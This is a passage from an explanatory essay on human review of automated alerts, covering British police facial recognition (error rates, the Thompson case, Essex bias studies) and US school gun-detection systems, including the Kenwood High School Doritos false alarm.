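The operator can't fill that gap, because the software blurs the face of everyone who hasn't set off an alert and immediately deletes their facial measurements. In a 2020 case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal said this kind of deletion, before anyone can look at the data, was "crucial". Deletion protects people's privacy, but it also means the police can't review a deployment to count the wanted people they missed, so they have to test for misses with volunteers.

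An officer who thinks a match is viable usually makes a second check by talking to the person. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a similar procedure, in which officers consider how alike the images are, the score and conditions such as the environment, and may then ask the person to confirm who they are. The alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. A conversation can produce evidence that a photograph can't, such as a name or a driving licence, but it requires stopping a person who may be innocent.

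The Met's figures give a rough idea of how well the first check, in which officers compare the pictures, catches errors. In the year to September 2025, the system raised 10 false alerts. Police did not stop four of those people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. None of the false alerts led to an arrest. Officers comparing the pictures therefore caught at most 4 of the 10 errors, since some of the four people may have just walked off. With only ten cases, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

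### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people affected by violence, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

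Two checks failed in this case. The software measures resemblance, and brothers often look alike, so an officer comparing the photographs could easily have made the same mistake. The documents did not depend on Thompson's face, so they were a better test and should have helped him, but they did not end the stop.

The officers may have had some reason to doubt the documents. POST reports that the Met had 2,077 alerts for the year, of which 2,067 were correct. Suppose that officers stopped everyone flagged, that 1 in 100 people on the watchlist could produce convincing documents in another name, and that 90% of innocent people carried their own. About 21 listed people and 9 innocent ones would then show convincing documents, so an officer who believed the alert anyway would be right more than two-thirds of the time. If only 1 in 1,000 listed people could produce such documents, the numbers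 would be about 2 and 9, and the officer should let the person go.

The figures for documents are invented, but they illustrate a side effect of better software. When nearly all alerts are right, the few people wrongly flagged need much stronger evidence to persuade an officer than the driving licence that would quickly clear them if most alerts were wrong. A force could reduce this problem by telling officers in advance which documents should end a stop.

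An alert should make an officer more suspicious, but it can also sway the officer too much. In the face-matching experiments described earlier, a displayed answer shifted volunteers' judgment of two photographs, though they never met the person pictured. Mike Neville, a former Met detective, told the New Statesman (2026) that officers are becoming led by the technology. Neville is well informed but not neutral, because he founded the Met's unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, and thinks AI has stymied its work.

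### One set of errors, two percentages

Western Australia's police trialled live facial recognition at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Of the alerts raised, 3.1% were wrong.

Both percentages are correct. The first is the chance that the camera will flag a passer-by who is not on the list, about 1 in 153,000. The second is the chance that an alert is wrong, about 1 in 32. An officer who had heard only the first figure would trust an alert far too much.

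These percentages differed widely between two British deployments. The figures for the British Transport Police, who police the railways, come from a trial at London stations reported in Big Brother Watch's *Metro* (2026).

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
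| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 trial | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met and the British Transport Police wrongly flagged about the same share of faces, but nearly all of the Met's alerts were right, while the only alert from the British Transport Police's station cameras was wrong. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but the difference fits the base-rate effect explained earlier, because the Met's cameras found more than 2,000 people on its watchlists and the station cameras found none.

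The same force can expect different results in different crowds. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's cameras raised 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, a third of the usual number for a crowd that size. If the system had wrongly flagged people at its average rate, one or two of the 15 alerts, or about 10%, would have been wrong.

The per-face figure is also an average over people whose risks differ greatly. Most passers-by don't resemble anyone on the watchlist, so a camera could scan them every day without raising an alert, but someone who closely resembles a listed person may trigger one each time they pass. Thompson therefore had good reason to fear that the system would misidentify him again, even if the average rate is low.

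Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends heavily on who walked past the cameras. If half of the passers-by were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the 10 alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about once in 2,400 times.

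Even a real imbalance would not prove that the software works worse on Black faces. If Black people make up a large share of the watchlist, Black passers-by have more chances of resembling somebody on it. To tell these two explanations apart, the police would need to know the make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist, but the system blurs and deletes most of the information that would describe the crowd.

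The police also count their own errors. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, says that forces in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework", according to Biometric Update. The share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to generous counting, but the totals don't show whether it came from the software, the threshold or the choice of watchlists.

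### Why Essex stopped, and restarted at 55

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. It commissioned the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, to each study whether the software treats people equally. The Cambridge results arrived first, and the force suspended its deployments. The public learned of the suspension only from an audit by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Essex had last used the cameras on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

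The Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, as Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports. It recognised Black people more often than people from other groups, and the difference was statistically significant.

The National Physical Laboratory's report, which came three months later, used footage from earlier tests for the Met and South Wales Police. According to Gadget Review's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns*, with a watchlist of 18,000 images the system recognised 89% of the people it should have and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others. The laboratory also found that the system recognised Black men most easily, but did not consider the difference statistically significant. It found no significant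 bias of either kind at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65, which are on a scale that isn't comparable with the Met's.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggested. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that both studies found the same group easiest to recognise and that neither found that the system disproportionately flagged innocent people. The studies disagree about whether the difference in correct matches could be due to chance. A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference, and the laboratory's older footage may not have reflected conditions in Essex.

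A difference between racial groups in the rate of correct matches can cause harm, even though everyone affected is on the watchlist. If two men are wanted for the same offence and the camera is more likely to recognise the Black man, he is more likely to face arrest. Officers can't correct this by checking alerts more carefully, because there is no alert to check when the white man walks past unrecognised.

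Essex Police also reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of a disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. That is reassuring about how officers treated the people the system flagged, but it can't settle the disagreement between the studies because the review leaves out everyone the cameras missed. The force also does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't work out what share of each group on them it found.

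Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, which threshold to use. He advised against going below 50 except in exceptional circumstances, and against going above 55 because the cameras would miss too many dangerous offenders. At 51, the system would have found 1.7% more people, but he thought this was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The force chose 55, the only threshold in his range that the laboratory had found equitable.

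By March 2026 the force was preparing to resume after revising its policies and updating the software. Corsight says the update reduced the disparity, but the new version needs to be tested because the earlier results may no longer apply.

The laboratory also found that the system easily met a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, but that requirement is very loose. Applied to the 3 million faces the Met scanned in a year, it would allow nearly 3,000 false alerts, more than all the alerts the Met received. Even the laboratory's figure of 0.017% would have meant about 500 false alerts.

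### What the High Court decided

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge brought by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, against the Met's policy on live facial recognition. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use it, why and against whom, and so failed the European Convention on Human Rights' requirement that an intrusion on private life be "in accordance with the law". They did not argue that live facial recognition is always unlawful.

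The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on similar grounds in 2020. The force's rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One watchlist category covered any "other persons where intelligence is required", which could have included almost anybody.

The Met adopted its present policy in September 2024, more than six months after Thompson's stop. It allows live recognition at crime or missing-person "hotspots", to protect major events and important infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be present. Each of these three uses has its own rules on who may be on the watchlist. A senior officer must also assess whether the deployment is proportionate, and refuse it if it isn't. The High Court found that these rules together were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

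The rules still let the police choose from many locations. To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and ranks each one against the others in its local command area. A hexagon can qualify if it is in the top quarter for crime or for the rate at which crime is rising. Because the ranking is relative, even a very safe command area has hexagons in the top quarter. Police may also place cameras on access routes within about 300 metres. The claimants thought this opened up too much of London, but the court considered whether rules governed the choice, not how many places the rules allowed.

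These rules determine whose faces the cameras scan and whom the software looks for before any officer receives an alert. Baum and Laux recognise this kind of advance control as a form of oversight. The court did not have to decide whether officers are good at comparing faces or what the threshold should be. It excluded expert reports on how effective live recognition is and how much of London it covers, because they were irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful.

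The claimants also chose not to argue that the policy was disproportionate, meaning that its benefits do not justify the intrusion. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers the important questions that this narrow challenge left open. The judges declined to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, like those the Met had installed in Croydon, south London. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the claimants were set to appeal their defeat.

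### Searching a database after a crime

In a retrospective search, the police have time to check properly because they don't have to act before someone walks away. An operator submits a picture from a camera, phone or social media page, and the software lists the most similar faces on file. The operator decides whether any of them is a possible match and, if so, passes it to the investigating officer. According to the UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the operator and the investigating officer must both compare the faces by eye, and the result counts as intelligence, not evidence. The investigator must look for something else that connects the person to the crime.

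The size of the database makes this necessary. Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million facial images, many times more than a watchlist. In the earlier watchlist example, one comparison in 100 million produced a false match. At that rate, about one search in six of the national database would turn up at least one wrong person. The error rate can easily be higher in real searches, since the picture may be a dark or blurred frame from a security camera. The culprit may also be missing from the database, in which case every face on the list is wrong.

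Most facial recognition searches produce no match or lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 matches or leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. The searches can still be useful, because each one is quick and a single lead may solve a serious crime. But because leads are rare, an investigator who gets a promising match may be reluctant to discard it.

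In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published its findings on retrospective search after visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency. Its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the technology a valuable tool when officers use it appropriately. But some investigators did not know that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as finding a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

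A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that misunderstanding is common. Of the 779 database users who replied, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the exact shares are uncertain. The inspectors also found that less experienced investigators were more likely to ask for searches and tended to understand the technology's limits least.

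Audits should reveal such problems, and forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. The figures that LBC reports for England and Wales are poor:

| Result of the national audit check | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not open the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent incomplete information or none | 22 |

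Only 12 of the 43 forces showed that they had checked enough records. British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, so even a small share of uncorroborated matches could affect many people. The inspectors could not establish how often matches went uncorroborated, and forces often lacked the records to show whether the searches helped solve crimes.

The ICO found a similar contrast between live and retrospective recognition when it audited the Met. All three of its urgent recommendations concerned retrospective search, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. In Britain, the checks on retrospective matches seem to be weaker than those on live matches, even though live recognition attracts the protests and court cases.

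### A threshold that relied on the human check

The shortage of training matters more because the police had cited training as a reason for accepting a less accurate setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that in 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the national database's software misidentified Black people, Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than white men. Police chiefs raised the match threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. Forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects, and in November 2024, the same month that chief constables learned of the change, the police chiefs' council lowered the threshold again.

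According to the UK government, the police are confident that training and established practice protect the public from the bias. They could be right if operators reliably reject the extra false matches, but many forces don't keep the records needed to estimate how often they do.

The operator's job is also harder with some groups. If the software lists more wrong faces when the suspect is a Black woman, the operator must reject more lookalikes to give her the same protection as a white man. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The Home Office says independent tests found a newer algorithm from Idemia to be highly accurate and free of bias, and the government plans to make it available to police in 2027.

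### Evidence that doesn't come from the face

Big Brother Watch lists two people as victims of wrongful arrests: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London, whose case went to court. The group campaigns against the technology, and its account is brief. Under the official procedure, an operator and an investigator must both check a match before it leads to an arrest, and the investigator also needs other evidence, so if police arrest the wrong person after a search, either all of these checks failed or someone skipped one.

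Like the two inspectors in the earlier example, an operator and an investigator who compare the same photographs are likely to make the same mistake. A witness is likely to make it too, because the software searches millions of photographs for the person who looks most like the culprit. If the police then put that person's picture in a line-up with five others, a witness who only half remembers the culprit will tend to choose it, even if it shows the wrong person. The witness's choice is not independent confirmation of the match, because both depend on the same resemblance.

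In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a facial recognition search. The settlement bars police from arresting anyone on the basis of a match alone. They also may not put the matched person in a photo line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit past cases in which police had used a facial recognition search to obtain an arrest warrant.

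Phone location data, a fingerprint or a purchase record would count as independent evidence because an innocent lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have left it. Similarly, the electrical test in the inspection example caught faults that a second inspector would have missed. The British rule that a match is only intelligence is also meant to make police look for independent evidence. Detroit's rule is more specific because it also covers line-ups, which an officer might otherwise accept as corroboration.

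The Met began testing a third use of facial recognition in November 2026, in which an officer photographs one person with a phone and searches the force's custody pictures. According to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*, 100 officers will take part for six months. They may use it in the street only if they believe the person has committed an offence, cannot establish who the person is, and suspect the person has refused to give their details or has lied. They may also use it after an arrest or detention. In either case, the officer has a reason to be interested in the person before the software returns a result, which is not required for a live alert.

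### The case for scanning crowds, and the case against

Police mainly cite arrests as the benefit of facial recognition. The Met says live recognition has led to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, some of them for rape and domestic abuse, and that over 2,000 of those arrested have since appeared in court. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that the Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Police also use the technology to find missing people. Essex Police argues that it is often less intrusive than other ways of finding someone, and HMICFRS says retrospective search has reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media.

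There is strong evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but only weak evidence so far that they reduce crime. Arrest totals do not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway. The Home Office has pointed to a fall in crime in Croydon while the cameras were there, but the fall may have had other causes. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that resulted from live recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

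Civil-liberties groups object to both wrongful stops and the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch (2025) calls live recognition a mass surveillance tool and notes that most of the people the Met's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures of 962 arrests from 2,067 correct alerts are consistent with this. Many watchlists include people subject to court orders, whom the police may want to check on without arresting.

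Having officers check every alert does not address this second objection. In one year, the Met's cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts for officers to review. The software measured more than 99.9% of those faces, found no match and deleted the data without any officer making a decision. The courts accept that even this brief processing interferes with the right to private life.

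In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal considered the effect on a passer-by who was not on the list to be negligible, and held that it did not become weightier because many other people were affected in the same way. The court described this as a matter of judgment, "not multiplication". Campaigners such as Carlo give the effect more weight, partly because they are concerned about the crowd as a whole. If people stay away from a protest because police cameras might identify them, the loss is hard to find by examining one passer-by at a time. The Met's policy requires senior officers to consider this effect before they approve a deployment, but it leaves the decision to the police.

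Better software would weaken the argument about wrongful stops but not the one about scanning. It may even lead to more scanning, since wide use of an accurate system is easier to justify. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police nationally, wants a national watchlist of the most serious offenders. He would still limit each deployment to relevant areas, so cameras at a football match between London and Manchester teams would look for people wanted in those two cities. Longer lists would find more offenders but also produce more false alerts.

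In November 2026, the British government announced plans for a specific law on police facial recognition, to be included in its Police Reform Bill. Police could use live recognition only where they believed that wanted people could be present. They would need independent tests showing that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race, and a new regulator could stop deployments that broke the rules. "Could be present" is a weak limit in a city as large as London, and much would therefore depend on the regulator. It would be an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense because it would take no part in checking individual matches. To notice a pattern of bad matches, it would need the kind of records that 22 forces failed to supply in full.

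## Who decides when a security camera raises an alarm?

Officers who get a facial recognition match usually have time to check it, because most people on a watchlist are not about to hurt anyone. There is less time when someone may be holding a gun in a school corridor. Several companies sell software that searches images from a school's existing security cameras for visible guns. When the software flags a possible gun, a person has seconds or minutes to decide from a picture whether armed police should go to the school.

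Two of the main American suppliers, Omnilert and ZeroEyes, differ in who makes the decision. In Baltimore County, Maryland, which uses Omnilert, the school district's safety staff decide. ZeroEyes leaves the decision to analysts at its own operations centre.

### Two routes from camera to police

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the district's official procedure. When the software finds an object that looks like a firearm, it generates an alert, which trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel. They notify the county police if they validate the alert, and nobody should take further action if they cancel it. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

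In at least one case, a company employee checked the image before the school district received it. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the company's monitoring team thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds. The team also sent a short video and the camera's location. Omnilert deliberately keeps this first check loose. It told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*) that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

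The ZeroEyes route is shorter. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that systems like this send suspicious images to a remote operations centre and automatically alert the local police once someone there validates an image. ZeroEyes says its analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that they never see live video.

| | Baltimore County with Omnilert | ZeroEyes |
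|---|---|---|
| First human check | Omnilert's monitoring team | ZeroEyes' analysts |
| Second human check | District safety staff | None before the police receive the alert |
| Who decides to call the police | District safety staff | ZeroEyes' analysts |
| Time from image to decision | About two minutes in the best-documented case | Reportedly less than five seconds |
| What happens automatically | Staff and some police officers receive the alert, and later any cancellation | Police receive the alert once an analyst has confirmed it |

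Both arrangements officially put a human in the loop, but under the second one nobody at the school has to agree before the police hear about a gun. The five seconds are also supposed to cover the whole process, which leaves an analyst only a moment to look. Workers in the Siemens experiment took about five seconds to judge a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one beside it. District staff can take longer, and they may know that the drama club is rehearsing or be able to phone someone in the building. But a central team can watch around the clock and doesn't depend on a school employee noticing a message in the evening.

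A company that alerts the police directly also needs a stricter standard than Omnilert applied in Baltimore County. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by the state inspector general. If Omnilert's team checked all of those alerts first, sending officers to each one would have made more than 99% of the visits unnecessary. A stricter check would avoid most of those visits, but it could also discard an unclear picture of a real gun.

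### Seventeen minutes at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos his coach had given him. The times below come from the school district, except for the 7:21 dispatch, which comes from a lawsuit summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

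| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a county police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

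The three reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Officers drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. A new text message is easy to miss while zooming in on a student's hand on a phone, and the principal missed the one cancelling the alert. She told the investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and spoken to the police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

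The principal herself may have doubted that the object was a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, mentions a message in which she wrote that it "might not" be one. If so, her doubt did not reach the officers who responded. An officer who expects an armed suspect will behave differently from one who has been told that a camera may have mistaken something for a gun.

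The cancellation failed because the district's procedure controlled only one route to the police. Officially, the safety staff were what Baum and Laux call a gate, because they had to validate the alert before anyone called the police. But Omnilert had already sent the picture to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. All of them except the reviewers had to notice a second message to learn that the alert had been cancelled. A principal could phone an officer without anyone's approval, and a screenshot of the alert would not show the later cancellation.

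According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The police had reason to know there was no gun, because one of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant. But the call to the precinct was an ordinary report from a colleague, and apparently nobody checked it against the alert. Requiring dispatchers to ask whether an alert is still active would take little effort and might have stopped the response at 7:21.

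The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and a rough calculation shows why that might matter. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be about 4,400 a year. If 15 people receive each one, and a recipient mistakenly reports a cancelled alert to the police once in 50,000 times, the county should expect about 1.3 mistaken reports a year. With three recipients, it should expect roughly one every four years. The rate of one in 50,000 is invented, but the expected number of mistaken reports is proportional to the number of recipients whatever the rate is.

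Alerting more people can help, because a principal who hears of a real gun at once can move students away from it, and may notice if the reviewers have cancelled an alert by mistake. The district could keep most of that benefit by notifying the principal only when its staff have validated an alert or have failed to respond within a minute. The delay would have done no harm at Kenwood, but it could be serious in a real attack.

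The inspector general also recommended training twice a year and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. Earlier training is hard to assess, because the district told investigators it had trained administrators in person but provided no attendance logs. Training is also a weak remedy for a message that people can't see while they are looking at the picture. Printing "cancelled" across the picture would be better.

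Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, told CBS News that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to signal an alert for people to examine (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). That describes the software fairly but is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, which was meant to keep the police away unless somebody had confirmed a threat. In November 2026 the district told TMZ that it still used Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

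### What the students allege

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others on 17 November 2026, alleging unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. They want damages, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they also want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on their claims yet.

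Some of the allegations go further than the inspector general's findings. Engel says that the principal "overrides the cancellation", which suggests that she knew about it, but the inspector general found that she had missed it. A court may have to decide which account is right. The answer affects the remedy, because a clearer display would help a principal who missed the notice but not one who saw it and disagreed.

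The students' lawyers also say that the officers had a photograph of Allen holding the bag, but the complaint alleges that they did not look at it before they drew their guns. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) adds that they had not seen the cancellation either. One of the lawyers, Len Kamdang, told Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that the case is "about how human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". If all of this is true, the officers came because of the picture but did not check it.

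The photograph might not have helped much. Omnilert's spokesman said most people think the object looks like a gun even when they know it isn't one, and blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the picture when the police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips and "in no sort of way" like a gun. The company has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy. The three officials who cancelled the alert evidently agreed with Allen, although they also had the video.

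According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. As with the scores described earlier, this doesn't necessarily mean there was a 90% chance of a gun. The alert would be more useful if it included how many of the last thousand alerts with a similar rating turned out to show a gun.

All four students are Black, and Allen's family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias in the software, reasoning that it considers objects and movement and ignores a person's race and gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes with one group than another, for example if its training pictures showed few dark-skinned hands holding harmless things. Finding out would require comparing false-alert rates between groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have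 reported a group of white students, which no test of the software could answer.

### A clarinet, and a gun that no camera saw

At Kenwood, a second reviewer corrected the first. In December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The image went to the company's analysts, who passed it on as a possible gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes defended the alert, saying the student had been holding the instrument like a rifle.

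If the clarinet looked like a rifle in the picture, a second analyst might well have made the same mistake. A teacher who knew that the student played in the band would have had information that wasn't in the picture. But reaching a teacher takes time, and the direct route is appealing mainly because it is faster.

How much a fast alert helps depends on when the gun comes into view. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired 10 shots in a cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. If a camera had spotted the gun when he first raised it, an alert after five seconds would have arrived during the shooting, and an alert delayed two minutes by a review would have arrived long after it. The police could not have arrived in time either way. A fast alert helps most when somebody carries a visible gun across a car park some minutes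 before an attack, or when the attack lasts longer.

The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert for anyone to review. The company told Undark that the student had not shown the weapon within view of the cameras that were searching for guns. It has since recommended that schools turn on detection for all eligible cameras. That would close some gaps, but cameras cannot see a gun inside a bag or under a coat. Critics of the school's security say that metal detectors, which the school did not have, would probably have found the gun.

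A district that judged its system by how well staff handled alerts would have recorded no failure on the day of the shooting.

### What can happen without anybody's approval

The first automatic response is usually the alert. According to the lawsuit, the Baltimore County district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an image, before the district's own staff had reviewed it. Schools can also link gun detection to door locks, sirens and recorded announcements, so that one person's confirmation sets them all off at once.

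It would make more sense to require different amounts of evidence for different responses. As in the factory example, a response is worthwhile when the probability of a gun is above *F*/(*E* + *F*), where *F* is the harm of responding when there is no gun and *E* is the harm of failing to respond to a real one. Suppose that failing to respond to a real gun is 200 times as bad as a needless lockdown. The school should then lock its doors if the chance of a gun is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If sending armed police to confront a harmless student is 20 times as bad as a needless lockdown, the threshold for sending them is 20/220, or about 9%.

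These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them. Still, as long as a needless armed confrontation is rated much worse than a needless lockdown, some doubtful pictures will justify locking the doors but not drawing guns. A reviewer who can only validate or cancel can't make that distinction. A third option might be to send an officer to look, with a warning that the object is unconfirmed. The formula also omits a drawback of the lower threshold, since students who go through a lockdown every few weeks will eventually stop taking it seriously.

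Security companies that guard building sites, car parks and shops can choose from more responses. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary with the product and its settings.

| Response | What a person approves | Likely result of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded warning from a loudspeaker | Only the area and hours, in advance | A startled passer-by |
| Live warning by a remote guard | The guard looks at the video and decides to speak | Much the same, though the guard can apologise |
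| Drone sent to film the scene | Usually the launch; some drones launch on an alarm, under rules set in advance | Unwanted filming and noise |
| Guard sent to the site | An operator confirms the alert before sending anyone | A wasted trip, or a confrontation |

A system can reasonably play a recorded warning without human approval, because the warning does little harm and is useless if it plays after the thief has left. This is about level 7 or 8 on the ten-level scale, depending on whether the system notifies anyone that it played the warning. The case for requiring approval is stronger with a drone, because it may fly over neighbours who have nothing to do with the alarm.

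Sending a guard adds a second reviewer with better information than the first, so the response is not fully automatic. The officers who arrived at Kenwood were also in a position to review the alarm, since they could see the four teenagers at close range within seconds, but the students were in handcuffs before the officers had looked properly. Whether a person on the scene works as a check depends on what their orders tell them to do before they assess the situation.

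### What the alert counts leave out

Published claims from the vendors ZeroEyes and Omnilert are not enough to calculate an error rate. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Omnilert says its software is in more than 600 schools, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes its claim that the system "distinguishes guns from inert objects". For ZeroEyes, the calculation would also require the number of guns that its cameras failed to detect and the number of harmless objects that its analysts confirmed as guns. It would also help to know how many of the 1,000 were toys.

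It is also unclear what the most widely quoted figure for Baltimore County measures. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports, citing the lawsuit, that the inspector general found more than 99% of alerts to be false positives. The Baltimore Banner's account of the same report says fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. An alert can be correct without requiring a call, such as when the software detects the pistol on a police officer's belt. Most of the alerts were probably still false, because guns rarely appear on camera, but the exact share is unknown.

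As with facial recognition, a large share of alerts can be false even if each camera rarely raises a false one. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the county's schools, so at 12 false alerts a day the average camera would raise one about every two years. Neither the share of false alerts nor the rate per camera indicates how many guns the system would miss.

Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting in places like schools, partly because school shootings are so rare that even a very good system would have few chances to prevent one.

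A district could measure misses without waiting for an attack. After warning the police, staff could carry replica guns past the cameras in an empty school, in different light and at different distances. If the system detected the gun in all of 60 tests, its miss rate under those conditions would probably be below 5%, by the same rule that applied to the steel pictures. Staff could also send a practice alert, cancel it and count how many recipients knew about the cancellation five minutes later, which would have been a more useful test at Kenwood than the one with replica guns.

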